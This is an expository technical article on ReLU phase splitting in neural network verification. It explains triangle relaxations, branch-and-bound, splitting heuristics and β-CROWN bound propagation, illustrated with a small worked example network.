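# ReLU phase splitting in neural network verification

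## ReLU networks, verification and unstable neurons

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing usually cannot do this because the region holds far more inputs than anyone can try. Phase splitting, one of the field's main tools, applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. When a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) cannot determine the sign of a ReLU's input and this blocks the proof, it can split the problem into two, assuming a different sign in each, and solve both.

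### The network and the property

A ReLU network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies max(0, ·) to the result. The ReLU's input z is called the pre-activation, and its output h = max(0, z) is called the post-activation. Each neuron has two linear phases. It is active when z ≥ 0, where h = z, and inactive when z ≤ 0, where h = 0. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) handles convolutional layers as ordinary weighted sums in which some connections share weights, so they need no separate treatment.

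Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs is linear. If the phase of every neuron were known, the network would be a single linear function of its input, and a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, for which fast solvers exist) would find its smallest output. Verification is hard because the phases are unknown. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

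A property consists of a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. The region is typically a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input coordinate, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small ε. The requirement might be that the correct class scores higher than any other. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) brings all such requirements into one form by building them into the network. If the outputs y must satisfy c·y > b, a final linear layer is added to compute f = c·y − b. Further layers encode requirements joined by "and" or "or" by taking minima or maxima, which ReLUs can express. Verification then means checking whether the minimum of the network's single scalar output f over the box is at least zero. Bunel and colleagues require f to be strictly positive,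 which makes a difference only if the minimum is exactly zero.

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is enough to show most of what follows:

x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
z3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5
f = 0.3 − h3

We can check by hand that the property f ≥ 0 holds here. If neurons 1 and 2 are both active, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is active, the sum is either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. So z3 is at most −0.5, neuron 3 is inactive on the whole box, and f equals 0.3 everywhere. This argument uses one case for each combination of phases of the two neurons. The number of cases can double with each additional neuron, so it is better for a verifier to avoid enumerating them.

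### Proofs, counterexamples and "unknown"

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that f is at least zero on the entire box. A counterexample is an input in the box with f(x) < 0, which anyone can check by running the network. "Unknown" covers the remaining cases, most often because time ran out. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

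A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An attack that only searches for bad inputs can show that a property fails but cannot prove that it holds, and Bunel and colleagues class such methods as unsound. Fast methods that work on an approximation of the network are generally sound but incomplete, so they can prove some true properties but answer "unknown" on others. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that such a verifier may fail to certify a network that is perfectly robust.

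In this literature, soundness usually means soundness in exact arithmetic, but real tools compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete but implemented it in floating point, because exact fractions would have slowed it down at least tenfold. They measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored their equations from the original ones when it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but acknowledged that this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle the judges could have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the recomputed output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but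 the judges do not use the result to penalise a competitor's proof.

### Intermediate bounds

To approximate a neuron, a verifier first needs its intermediate bounds, which are numbers l and u that provably satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u for the pre-activation z throughout the region. Interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation, by adding up the worst cases over the ranges of the incoming values. In the example it yields [−2, 2] for both z1 and z2, which is exact. Then h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], and z3 gets the range [−2.5, 1.5]. The true range of z3 is [−2.5, −0.5]. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic allows h1 and h2 to both equal 2 at once, although z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

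The signs of l and u determine how a verifier handles the neuron. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input in the region; if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier replaces the ReLU with a linear function that matches it exactly on the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Current tools still use these three cases, including the bound calculator described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026). Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the verifier's bounds as well as on the network. For example, neuron 3 never switches phase, but with u = 1.5 a verifier has to treat it as unstable.

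Better bounds take more computation. A verifier can treat the pre-activation of a hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network, and minimise and maximise it over an approximation of the layers before it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe this recursion, which proceeds layer by layer because each layer's bounds are needed to calculate the next layer's, and note that a practical network may require millions of such sub-problems. Ehlers includes the description of a counterexample among the constraints, so that the bounds need to hold only for inputs that might violate the property, and repeats the calculation with the improved bounds as often as is worthwhile.

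### The triangle relaxation

Plot h against z for an unstable neuron and the graph is a bent line, flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rising to (u, u). A linear program cannot work with a bent line, because its feasible region must be convex (it must contain the straight segment between any two of its points). The smallest convex region that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers wrote it as three inequalities:

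h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last one is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For neurons 1 and 2 of the example, with l = −2 and u = 2, it is h ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the real neuron outputs 0, while the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1. In general the gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l), so it shrinks as either bound approaches zero.

The same triangle comes out of a different encoding. Each unstable neuron gets a phase indicator δ, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). These force h = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0, and h = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1. The encoding, which Bunel and colleagues take from earlier work by Tjeng and Tedrake, is exact as long as δ is 0 or 1, and it turns verification into a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.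 If δ can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the largest allowed h occurs where the two upper limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Both limits then equal u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle.

### From the relaxation to a lower bound on f

The verifier can pass the triangles directly to a linear programming solver. It keeps every linear equation of the network, replaces each unstable ReLU with its three inequalities and minimises f. Every actual behaviour of the network satisfies these constraints, so the solver's minimum is at most the network's true minimum. If the solver's minimum is zero or more, the property holds. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may be one that no input can produce.

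In the example, adding the upper edges for neurons 1 and 2 gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation contains points that reach this limit, for instance x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.5, where the real network has h1 = h2 = 1. So z3 can reach 0.5 in the relaxed network, and neuron 3, with bounds [−2.5, 0.5], stays unstable. Its triangle has a corner at (0.5, 0.5), so h3 can be 0.5 and f can fall to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The property is true, but this bound does not prove it. The relaxation error, the difference between the computed bound and the true minimum, is 0.5.

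That figure already depends a good deal on tight intermediate bounds. If the verifier had kept the interval-arithmetic bound u = 1.5 for neuron 3, the upper edge of the neuron's triangle would have been higher, reaching 1.125 at z3 = 0.5, and the bound on f would have been −0.825. Interval arithmetic alone gives a bound of −1.2.

Linear programs become slow on large networks, particularly when a verifier has to solve thousands of them. Linear bound propagation is faster. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely used form of it called CROWN, which replaces every unstable ReLU with two lines, one above the graph and one below. The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ αz for some slope α from 0 to 1, and the values 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower edges. CROWN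 works backward from f. It writes f in terms of the last layer's h values, then replaces each h with its lower line where the coefficient of h is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative, so that the result is always a valid lower bound on f. It repeats this through the earlier layers until only the inputs are left.

For the example, h3 has coefficient −1 in f, so its upper line h3 ≤ (z3 + 2.5)/6 applies:

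f ≥ 0.3 − (z3 + 2.5)/6 = 0.3 − (h1 + h2)/6.

The coefficients of h1 and h2 are negative as well, and their upper lines give

f ≥ 0.3 − (x1 + 2)/6.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1, where it is −0.2. Finding this minimum needs no solver, because the signs of a linear function's coefficients determine where it is smallest over a box. This makes the method fast. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Propagation and the linear program give the same bound in this example. In general, propagation with the same intermediate bounds can at best match the linear program, because the triangles already imply every line that propagation uses. How close it comes depends on the slopes α, which newer tools adjust by gradient ascent.

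The final linear bound also gives a candidate counterexample. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, set each input coordinate to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is zero or positive, and to the upper end if the coefficient is negative. Here that gives x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The verifier then runs the real network on this input. A negative output would make it a true counterexample, but here f is 0.3, so the violation exists only in the relaxed network. Li and colleagues call such a point a spurious counterexample.

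Salman and colleagues tested whether a tighter relaxation could close the gap without splitting. They used the triangle, the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU considered alone, and solved the resulting problems to optimality on networks trained on standard image data sets, which took more than 22 processor-years. The smallest perturbation at which an attack changed the classification was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest perturbation the relaxation could certify. Weak attacks might explain some of that difference, but the relaxation also fell well short in the comparisons that used exact answers. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* later presented tighter inequalities for single neurons, but its introduction also explains that the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier to compute than the original verification problem.

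### Branch-and-bound and its origins

Complete verifiers therefore combine relaxation with case distinction, a scheme long known in optimisation as branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on f for the whole problem. If the bound is zero or more, the verifier has proved the property. Otherwise, the verifier divides the problem into two subproblems that together cover the original, and bounds each of them. A phase split chooses an unstable neuron and adds z ≥ 0 to one subproblem and z ≤ 0 to the other, which removes that neuron's triangle from both. The verifier discards every subproblem whose bound is zero or more and splits the others again. It stops with a proof when no subproblems are left, or with a counterexample as soon as it finds a real input with negative f. Bunel and colleagues separate three design decisions within this loop, namely which subproblem to take next, how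 to split it and how to compute the bounds.

Dedicated verifiers began using phase splits with two programs from 2017. Katz and colleagues built one of them, Reluplex, on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex stores z and h as separate variables, lets them violate h = max(0, z) temporarily, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits on a neuron's phase only after repairing that neuron five times. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all of them and the commercial solver Gurobi answered three. According to its logs, Gurobi timed out whenever a query required case distinctions.

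Ehlers's program Planet uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for consistent assignments of true and false, to fix the phases of neurons step by step. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program with the triangle relaxation to check whether a counterexample could still exist under the phases fixed so far. If none could, the solver abandons that combination.

The two programs came from the tradition of logical solvers and looked rather different. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that both are instances of branch-and-bound with the same splitting rule. They differ in their bounds, since Reluplex replaces the upper edge of the triangle with the flat limit h ≤ u, which is looser because the edge never rises above u. This comparison suggested improvements, such as recomputing all intermediate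 bounds after each split. Together, these made verification almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. The 2018 paper also tested cutting the input box in half instead of splitting on phases. The longer 2020 version found that this works very well on small problems with few inputs but often fails on larger networks. For convolutional networks, it introduced a quick-to-compute rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

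The remaining bottleneck was the linear program inside the branch-and-bound loop. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best existing verifiers. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still relies on fast propagation combined with branch-and-bound.

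## What fixing a neuron's phase changes in the relaxed problem

Branch-and-bound makes progress when the subproblems have better bounds than their parent problem. A phase split changes the constraints of a single neuron, and these changes determine when the split must raise the bound and when it cannot.

### The two child problems

Take a relaxed problem, the parent, with an unstable neuron whose intermediate bounds are l < 0 < u. A split on this neuron creates two children. Each child keeps all the parent's other constraints, including the triangles of the other unstable neurons, and replaces the chosen neuron's triangle with two conditions:

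inactive child: l ≤ z ≤ 0 and h = 0
active child: 0 ≤ z ≤ u and h = z

The new inequality, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, is the split constraint. Because z is linear in the previous layer's outputs, the constraint defines a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), and each child is still a linear program. Every input belongs to at least one child, and inputs with z = 0 belong to both. Bunel and colleagues define branching in general as producing subproblems that do not overlap, but the children of their own ReLU split share this boundary. The overlap is harmless because h = 0 there in both children.

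The verifier gets the conditions for each phase from the triangle's formulas by setting u = 0 in the inactive child and l = 0 in the active child. When l = 0, the upper edge becomes h ≤ z. Combined with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, so h ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. Fixing the phase indicator δ at 0 or 1 in the integer encoding gives the same conditions.

A neuron that was stable before any split needs no sign constraint, because the verifier has already proved its sign for the whole region. After a split, z ≥ 0 is an assumption that may hold for only some inputs, so the verifier has to keep it as a constraint.

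### From a triangle to a line segment

The inactive child reduces the parent's triangle in the (z, h) plane to the segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0), and the active child reduces it to the segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). These segments are the two pieces of the ReLU's graph, so the relaxation is exact at this neuron in both children.

Two numbers measure what the split removes. The triangle has a base of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. The vertical gap between the upper edge and the true ReLU output depends on z:

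gap = u(z − l)/(u − l) for z ≤ 0
gap = −l(u − z)/(u − l) for z ≥ 0

The gap between the relaxation's upper bound and the ReLU is zero at both ends of [l, u] and largest at input 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). Neurons 1 and 2 of the running example both have l = −2 and u = 2, so each has a relaxation triangle of area 2 and a largest gap of 1.

Ranking neurons by area can give a different order from ranking them by gap. Li and colleagues compare a neuron with bounds [−2, 18] to one with bounds [−4, 4] and the same output weight. The areas are 18 and 8, but the largest gaps are 1.8 and 2. The verifier's spurious counterexample has z = 8 at the wide neuron and z = 0 at the narrow one, so the gaps at that point are 1 and 2. A rule that always split the widest neuron would remove the smaller of the two errors.

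Zero is the only splitting point that makes both children exact. If the verifier cut the range of z at some c > 0, the upper child would be exact, but the lower child would still contain the bend and would need a triangle of area |l|c/2.

### What exactness does and what the half-space does

A split makes the chosen neuron exact in the subproblem and removes every relaxed point outside the half-space for the chosen phase. In the running example, the triangle relaxation lets h1 + h2 reach 3, whereas the real network never exceeds 2. Consider the inactive child of neuron 1. If the verifier only added z1 ≤ 0 and kept the triangle, the maximum would stay at 3, because at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 the triangle allows h1 = 1 with z1 = 0, and h2 = 2. If the verifier only set h1 = 0 and left out z1 ≤ 0, the maximum would drop to 2, so the whole gain in this child comes from making the neuron exact.

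In the active child, the half-space z1 ≥ 0 keeps h1 from going negative, which a ReLU output never does. If the verifier sets h1 = z1 but omits z1 ≥ 0, h1 can fall to −2, at x1 = x2 = −1, and the minimum of h1 + h2 also falls to −2. This is still a valid lower bound, since omitting a constraint can only enlarge the region, but it is worse than the bound of 0 that the parent's triangles gave before the split. Adding z1 ≥ 0 brings the bound back to 0.

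The half-space also removes inputs. The constraint z1 ≤ 0 cuts the input box along a diagonal, and together with z2 ≤ 0 it implies x1 ≤ 0, which halves the range of x1. For a neuron deeper in the network, the half-space cuts the relaxed outputs of earlier layers and can keep points that no input produces. For instance, z3 ≥ 0 requires h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. No input satisfies this, but the linear program for the active child of neuron 3 is still feasible because the relaxed sum can reach 3. Removing inputs or relaxed points can also narrow the ranges of other neurons.

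### Why a child's bound is never worse

The minimum of a linear function cannot fall when the region it is minimized over shrinks. A child's bound is therefore at least as good as its parent's if the child's region lies inside the parent's. The two regions differ only in their constraints on the split neuron.

Every point of either child satisfies the parent's triangle inequalities, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the inactive child, h = 0 and l ≤ z ≤ 0, so both lower bounds hold, and the upper bound holds because its right-hand side is not negative. In the active child, h = z and 0 ≤ z ≤ u, so both lower bounds hold, and the upper bound holds because its right-hand side exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative. If a child has no feasible points, it contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it.

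After a split, the bound for the whole problem is the smaller of the two child bounds. The real minimum of f occurs at some input, that input belongs to one of the children, and that child's relaxation includes it. This gives

parent's bound ≤ smaller child bound ≤ true minimum of f.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove both inequalities for general partitions of the input region. Splitting a neuron in the first hidden layer partitions that region along z = 0. They prove the left inequality for networks with one hidden layer and state that it also holds for deeper ones.

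Their proof also covers a verifier that recomputes intermediate bounds in the child. If the new bounds satisfy l ≤ l′ and u′ ≤ u, the new triangle lies inside the old one. Both upper edges are straight lines, so comparing them at the two ends of the new range is enough. At l′ the new edge is 0 and the old one is at least 0. At u′ the new edge is u′, and the old one exceeds it by −l(u − u′)/(u − l), which is at least 0.

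The guarantee holds for the exact optimum of the linear program, provided the intermediate bounds are at least as good as the parent's. A verifier that recomputes these bounds with a looser method has to keep the better of the old and new bounds. The argument does not apply directly to linear bound propagation, which does not always reach the linear program's optimum.

### When a split leaves the bound where it was

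A split can also leave the bound unchanged. Suppose some optimal point of the parent's linear program already satisfies h = max(0, z) at the chosen neuron. If z ≥ 0 at that point, then h = z and the point is feasible for the active child. If z ≤ 0, then h = 0 and it is feasible for the inactive child. Either way, one child has the same minimum as the parent. The other child's minimum cannot be lower than the parent's, because a split only adds constraints, so the bound for the whole problem stays the same unless the verifier also tightens the intermediate bounds of other neurons.

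The converse holds as long as those other bounds stay fixed. The relaxed region is closed and bounded, so a child with feasible points reaches its minimum at one of them. If that minimum equals the parent's, that point is also optimal for the parent, and the split neuron is exact there. A split therefore improves both children if and only if the neuron is inexact at every optimal point of the parent.

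The relaxed maximum of h1 + h2 in the running example shows both outcomes:

| Subproblem | Relaxed maximum of h1 + h2 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |

In the inactive child, h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so h1 + h2 is at most 2. In the active child, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, and their sum still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, which was already optimal for the parent. At that input, z1 = 2 is the top corner of neuron 1's triangle, where the relaxation is exact, so all the error comes from neuron 2, which has z2 = 0 but h2 = 1 instead of 0. Recomputing neuron 2's bounds does not help, because z2 still ranges from −2 to 2 when z1 ≥ 0. Splitting the active child on neuron 2 lowers the bound to 2, the true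 maximum, in both new children.

No single split raises the bound on f for the whole problem. By symmetry, splitting on neuron 2 gives the same result as splitting on neuron 1. The relaxed minimum of f, −0.2, occurs at z3 = h3 = 0.5, which is also the top corner of neuron 3's triangle, so the active child of neuron 3 keeps the bound −0.2 while the inactive child reaches 0.3. Splitting on both neurons 1 and 2 completes the proof, provided the verifier then recomputes the bounds of neuron 3.

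A verifier can test this condition at the optimal point its solver returns, but the test is conclusive in only one direction. If the neuron is exact at that point, the split cannot help on its own. If the neuron is inexact there, the split may still fail, because the neuron may be exact at another optimal point. For example, the solver might return x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where neurons 1 and 2 both have a gap of 0.5. Li and colleagues' construction gives the candidate x1 = 1, x2 = −1, which puts the full gap of 1 at neuron 1. Splitting neuron 1 still leaves the maximum at 3 because of the optimal point at x2 = 1.

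One remedy is to try a split before committing to it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes filtered smart branching, the rule in α,β-CROWN, which shortlists neurons with a quick score and then simulates one level of branching on each. In the running example, simulating one level and scoring each neuron by its worse child would show no gain for any of them, because the benefit appears only at the second level. Bunel and colleagues score candidate cuts of the input box by the worse child but mention the better child, or the product of the two, as alternatives. These alternatives count an improvement on only one side, which can be useful because the verifier may be able to discard that side at once. *Learning to Split* (2025) illustrates this with a toy network. Splitting one neuron gives a child whose constraints contradict the violation the verifier is looking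 for, so the verifier closes that child immediately. If it splits a different neuron instead, it has to keep splitting.

### Bounding the error in advance

Anderson and colleagues also ask how large the relaxation error can be and how much of it a split is guaranteed to remove. They assume a network with one hidden layer, a bounded input region with flat sides (usually a box), and intermediate bounds that some input reaches. The goal is to maximize the output c1·h1 + … + cn·hn, so the relaxation error is the relaxed maximum minus the true one.

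The two maxima may occur at different inputs, but these inputs are no further apart than the diameter d of the region. The pre-activation of neuron i can therefore differ between them by at most ‖wi‖·d, where wi holds the neuron's weights and ‖wi‖ is their size in the norm that matches the one used for d. Let ri be the smaller of ‖wi‖·d and ui. Anderson and colleagues show that the relaxation error is at most a sum with one term for each neuron:

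ci·ui(ri − li)/(ui − li) if ci ≥ 0
|ci|·ri if ci < 0

In the worst case for a positive weight, the real neuron is at z = 0 with output 0, and the relaxed neuron is on the upper edge at z = ri. In the worst case for a negative weight, the relaxed neuron outputs 0 and the real neuron outputs ri.

If the verifier splits on neuron i, that neuron's term becomes |ci|·ri in the active child and zero in the inactive one. The guaranteed error after the split is the larger of the two totals. For a positive weight it is lower than before by

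ci·(−li)(ui − ri)/(ui − li),

and for a negative weight it does not change. The rule of Anderson and colleagues is to split on the neuron with the largest reduction. When ri is small, the reduction is close to ci·(−ui·li)/(ui − li), the neuron's weight times the largest gap of its triangle. They use this simpler product in their experiments and report no loss from doing so. Bunel and colleagues' score for ReLU splits contains the same product, with a coefficient from a backward pass in place of ci and an extra term for the neuron's constant.

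The theorem does not fully justify the rule, because it can distinguish unstable neurons only if their intermediate bounds li and ui are loose, and it assumes they are exact. If they are exact, two inputs in the region have pre-activations that differ by ui − li, so ‖wi‖·d is at least ui − li. For an unstable neuron, ui − li is more than ui, so ri equals ui, the error bound reduces to the sum of |ci|·ui, and the guaranteed reduction is zero for every neuron. In the running example, the theorem limits the error in h1 + h2 to 4 before and after a split, while the actual error is 1 both times. The case for the simpler product therefore rests on the geometry of the triangle and on experiments.

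Anderson and colleagues trained classifiers with one hidden layer on a breast cancer data set and two image data sets, and tried to certify 15 inputs for each with various perturbation sizes and numbers of splits. Their rule certified at least as many inputs as filtered smart branching in every setting. The largest advantage was about 20 percentage points, or about three of the 15 inputs.

They also prove that it is NP-hard to choose a given number of first-layer neurons to split so that the relaxed maximum is as low as possible. The proof reduces a known hard problem, choosing K of n finite sets with the smallest union, to this one. It builds a network with a first-layer neuron for each set and a second-layer neuron for each element, connected when the element belongs to the set. Each element in the union of the unsplit neurons' sets adds 1/16 to the relaxed maximum, so the best K neurons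 to leave unsplit correspond to the K sets with the smallest union.

This hardness comes from choosing many neurons jointly. A verifier can find the best single neuron in polynomial time by solving two linear programs for each candidate and comparing the results, but on a large network this is far too slow to repeat at every step. In their introduction, Anderson and colleagues describe the hard problem as finding the best partition into two parts, which is broader than what the proof covers.

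If the verifier partitions the region by the phases of all n neurons in the single hidden layer, the relaxation error vanishes, but the verifier may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear programs. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020), the conference paper that Anderson and colleagues extend, proved that the error also tends to zero as the partition becomes finer.

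Anderson and colleagues have no such theory for deep networks, and they call finding a worst-case optimal splitting rule for them an open problem. The obstacle is that a neuron in an early layer has no fixed output weight ci, because its effect on the output passes through later ReLUs that are also relaxed. They instead use a heuristic that treats each hidden layer as the output. It assigns a weight of −1 to the neuron with the largest activation in the layer at the unperturbed input, and a weight of 1 to the runner-up. Only positive weights count in the score, so at most one neuron per layer, the runner-up, gets a non-zero score.

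Anderson and colleagues measured the gain from a single split on small random networks with 5 inputs and 10 neurons in each hidden layer. The split lowered the relaxed maximum by 30.8% with one hidden layer, 3% with two, and 0.00% with three to six. From one to six layers, the relaxed maximum grew from about 10 to about 327,000. They attribute the shrinking gain to the triangle relaxation, which treats every neuron separately, so its errors compound from layer to layer. That is plausible, but the heuristic considers only one candidate per layer and may also have chosen poorly, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They also ran the same networks with a semidefinite relaxation, a tighter and usually slower method that partly accounts for how neurons depend on each other, and split on an input coordinate instead of a phase. A single split then still improved the bound by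 5 to 20% with two to six layers.

Splitting can still be useful on deep networks when one split gains almost nothing, as the running example showed with three neurons. Anderson and colleagues also put their heuristic into α,β-CROWN, where a proof can use many splits. With this heuristic, α,β-CROWN verified 30 of 56 images on a residual network for the CIFAR-10 data set and 60 of 72 on a smaller convolutional network. With a variant of filtered smart branching, it verified 30 and 61.

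## How split constraints enter fast bound calculations

A linear program enforces both parts of a phase split, the exact line and the half-space. Linear bound propagation, which runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs), handles the exact line easily but has no step that enforces the half-space. β-CROWN, a method from 2021, adds that step with little extra computation.

### What plain propagation leaves out

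After a split, propagation replaces the neuron's upper and lower lines with the exact line for its phase. *Fast and Complete* does this by raising the neuron's lower intermediate bound to 0 or lowering its upper one to 0. The rest of the backward pass runs as before and produces a linear function of the network's input. The verifier then directly computes the minimum of this function over the whole input box. This last step does not enforce the split constraint on the neuron's input z (z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0), so the minimum may lie at a point that belongs only to the other child.

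In the running example, using h1 = z1 without z1 ≥ 0 in the active child of neuron 1 lowers the bound on h1 + h2 from 0 to −2, whatever slope plain propagation picks for neuron 2. A verifier can keep the parent's bound of 0 instead, but then the split doesn't improve the bound here.

According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks that control physical systems, naive neuron splits may fail to tighten propagated bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two inputs x and y in [−1, 1]. Propagation bounds x + y by [−2, 2] and cannot use a constraint such as x − y ≥ 0 from another neuron. The constraint would not help in this case, because x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 both satisfy it and reach the ends of that interval. With a slightly different objective, however, ignoring the constraint gives looser bounds.

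### One constraint and one multiplier

Suppose a verifier minimises x1 + 0.5·x2 over the box [−1, 1]², subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0, which is the constraint that the active child of neuron 1 imposes. If the verifier ignores the constraint, the minimum is −1.5, at x1 = x2 = −1. The true minimum is −0.5. Since x2 ≥ −x1, the objective is at least 0.5·x1, which is at least −0.5 on the box, and the point x1 = −1, x2 = 1 attains this value.

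We bring the constraint into the objective by subtracting β(x1 + x2), where β ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. This amount is zero or positive wherever the constraint holds, so the new objective is no larger than the old one at those points. Minimising over the whole box also includes points that violate the constraint, which cannot raise the minimum. The result is therefore a valid lower bound for the constrained problem for every such β.

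The new objective is (1 − β)x1 + (0.5 − β)x2. Its minimum over the box has a simple formula, because each input goes to whichever end of its range makes its term negative:

−|1 − β| − |0.5 − β|

| β | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 |

The bound rises until β = 0.5, stays at −0.5 until β = 1, and then falls. Its highest value is the exact answer. At β = 2 the bound is worse than if the verifier had ignored the constraint, but it is still valid.

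The slope of this curve depends on which point minimises the new objective. For β below 0.5, the minimiser is x1 = x2 = −1, which violates the constraint by 2, so the bound rises by 2 for each unit of β. Between 0.5 and 1, the minimiser is x1 = −1, x2 = 1, which meets the constraint exactly, so raising β does not change the bound. Above 1, the minimiser is x1 = x2 = 1, which satisfies the constraint with slack, so the bound falls as β rises. An optimiser can therefore raise β while the minimiser violates the constraint and lower it while the minimiser has slack.

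With a single constraint, a verifier can skip this search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-and-Verify* that the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, with corners where an input's coefficient becomes zero (here at 0.5 and 1). Sorting the corners and finding where the slope changes sign gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, they optimise one multiplier at a time. In their test, the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten iterations, while their GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds and produced errors of similar size.

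### Carrying the multipliers back through the layers

A split constraint applies to a hidden neuron's pre-activation, which beyond the first layer is not a linear function of the input. β-CROWN therefore adds each constraint at the layer where it arises, and the backward pass propagates it to the input.

Wang and colleagues first write all split constraints of a layer as S·z ≤ 0, where z is the vector of pre-activations and S is a diagonal sign matrix. A neuron's entry in S is −1 if a split made the neuron active, +1 if a split made it inactive, and 0 if it has not been split. Each split neuron also gets a split multiplier β ≥ 0, so the sum βᵀ·S·z is never positive in the child subproblem.

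Suppose the backward pass has reached the post-activations h of some layer and produced the bound f ≥ A·h + c, where A is a row of coefficients and c is a constant. The pass then takes three steps to reach the previous layer.

1. Replace each ReLU with a line. This gives A·h ≥ A·D·z + A·d, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of the lines and d their intercepts. The slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, whether a split or the intermediate bounds settled its phase. For an unstable neuron, the sign of its coefficient in A decides, as in CROWN, between the lower line (slope α, intercept 0) and the upper line (slope u/(u − l), intercept −u·l/(u − l)).
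2. Add βᵀ·S·z. The coefficients of z become A·D + βᵀ·S.
3. Substitute z = W·h′ + b, where h′ holds the post-activations of the layer before, W the weights and b the constants.

The result has the same form as the starting point, with new coefficients and a new constant:

A′ = (A·D + βᵀ·S)·W
c′ = c + A·d + (A·D + βᵀ·S)·b

The pass starts with the weights and constant of the final layer and ends at the input. If the box has centre x0 and extends ε in each direction, the bound is

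A·x0 − ε(|A1| + … + |An|) + c,

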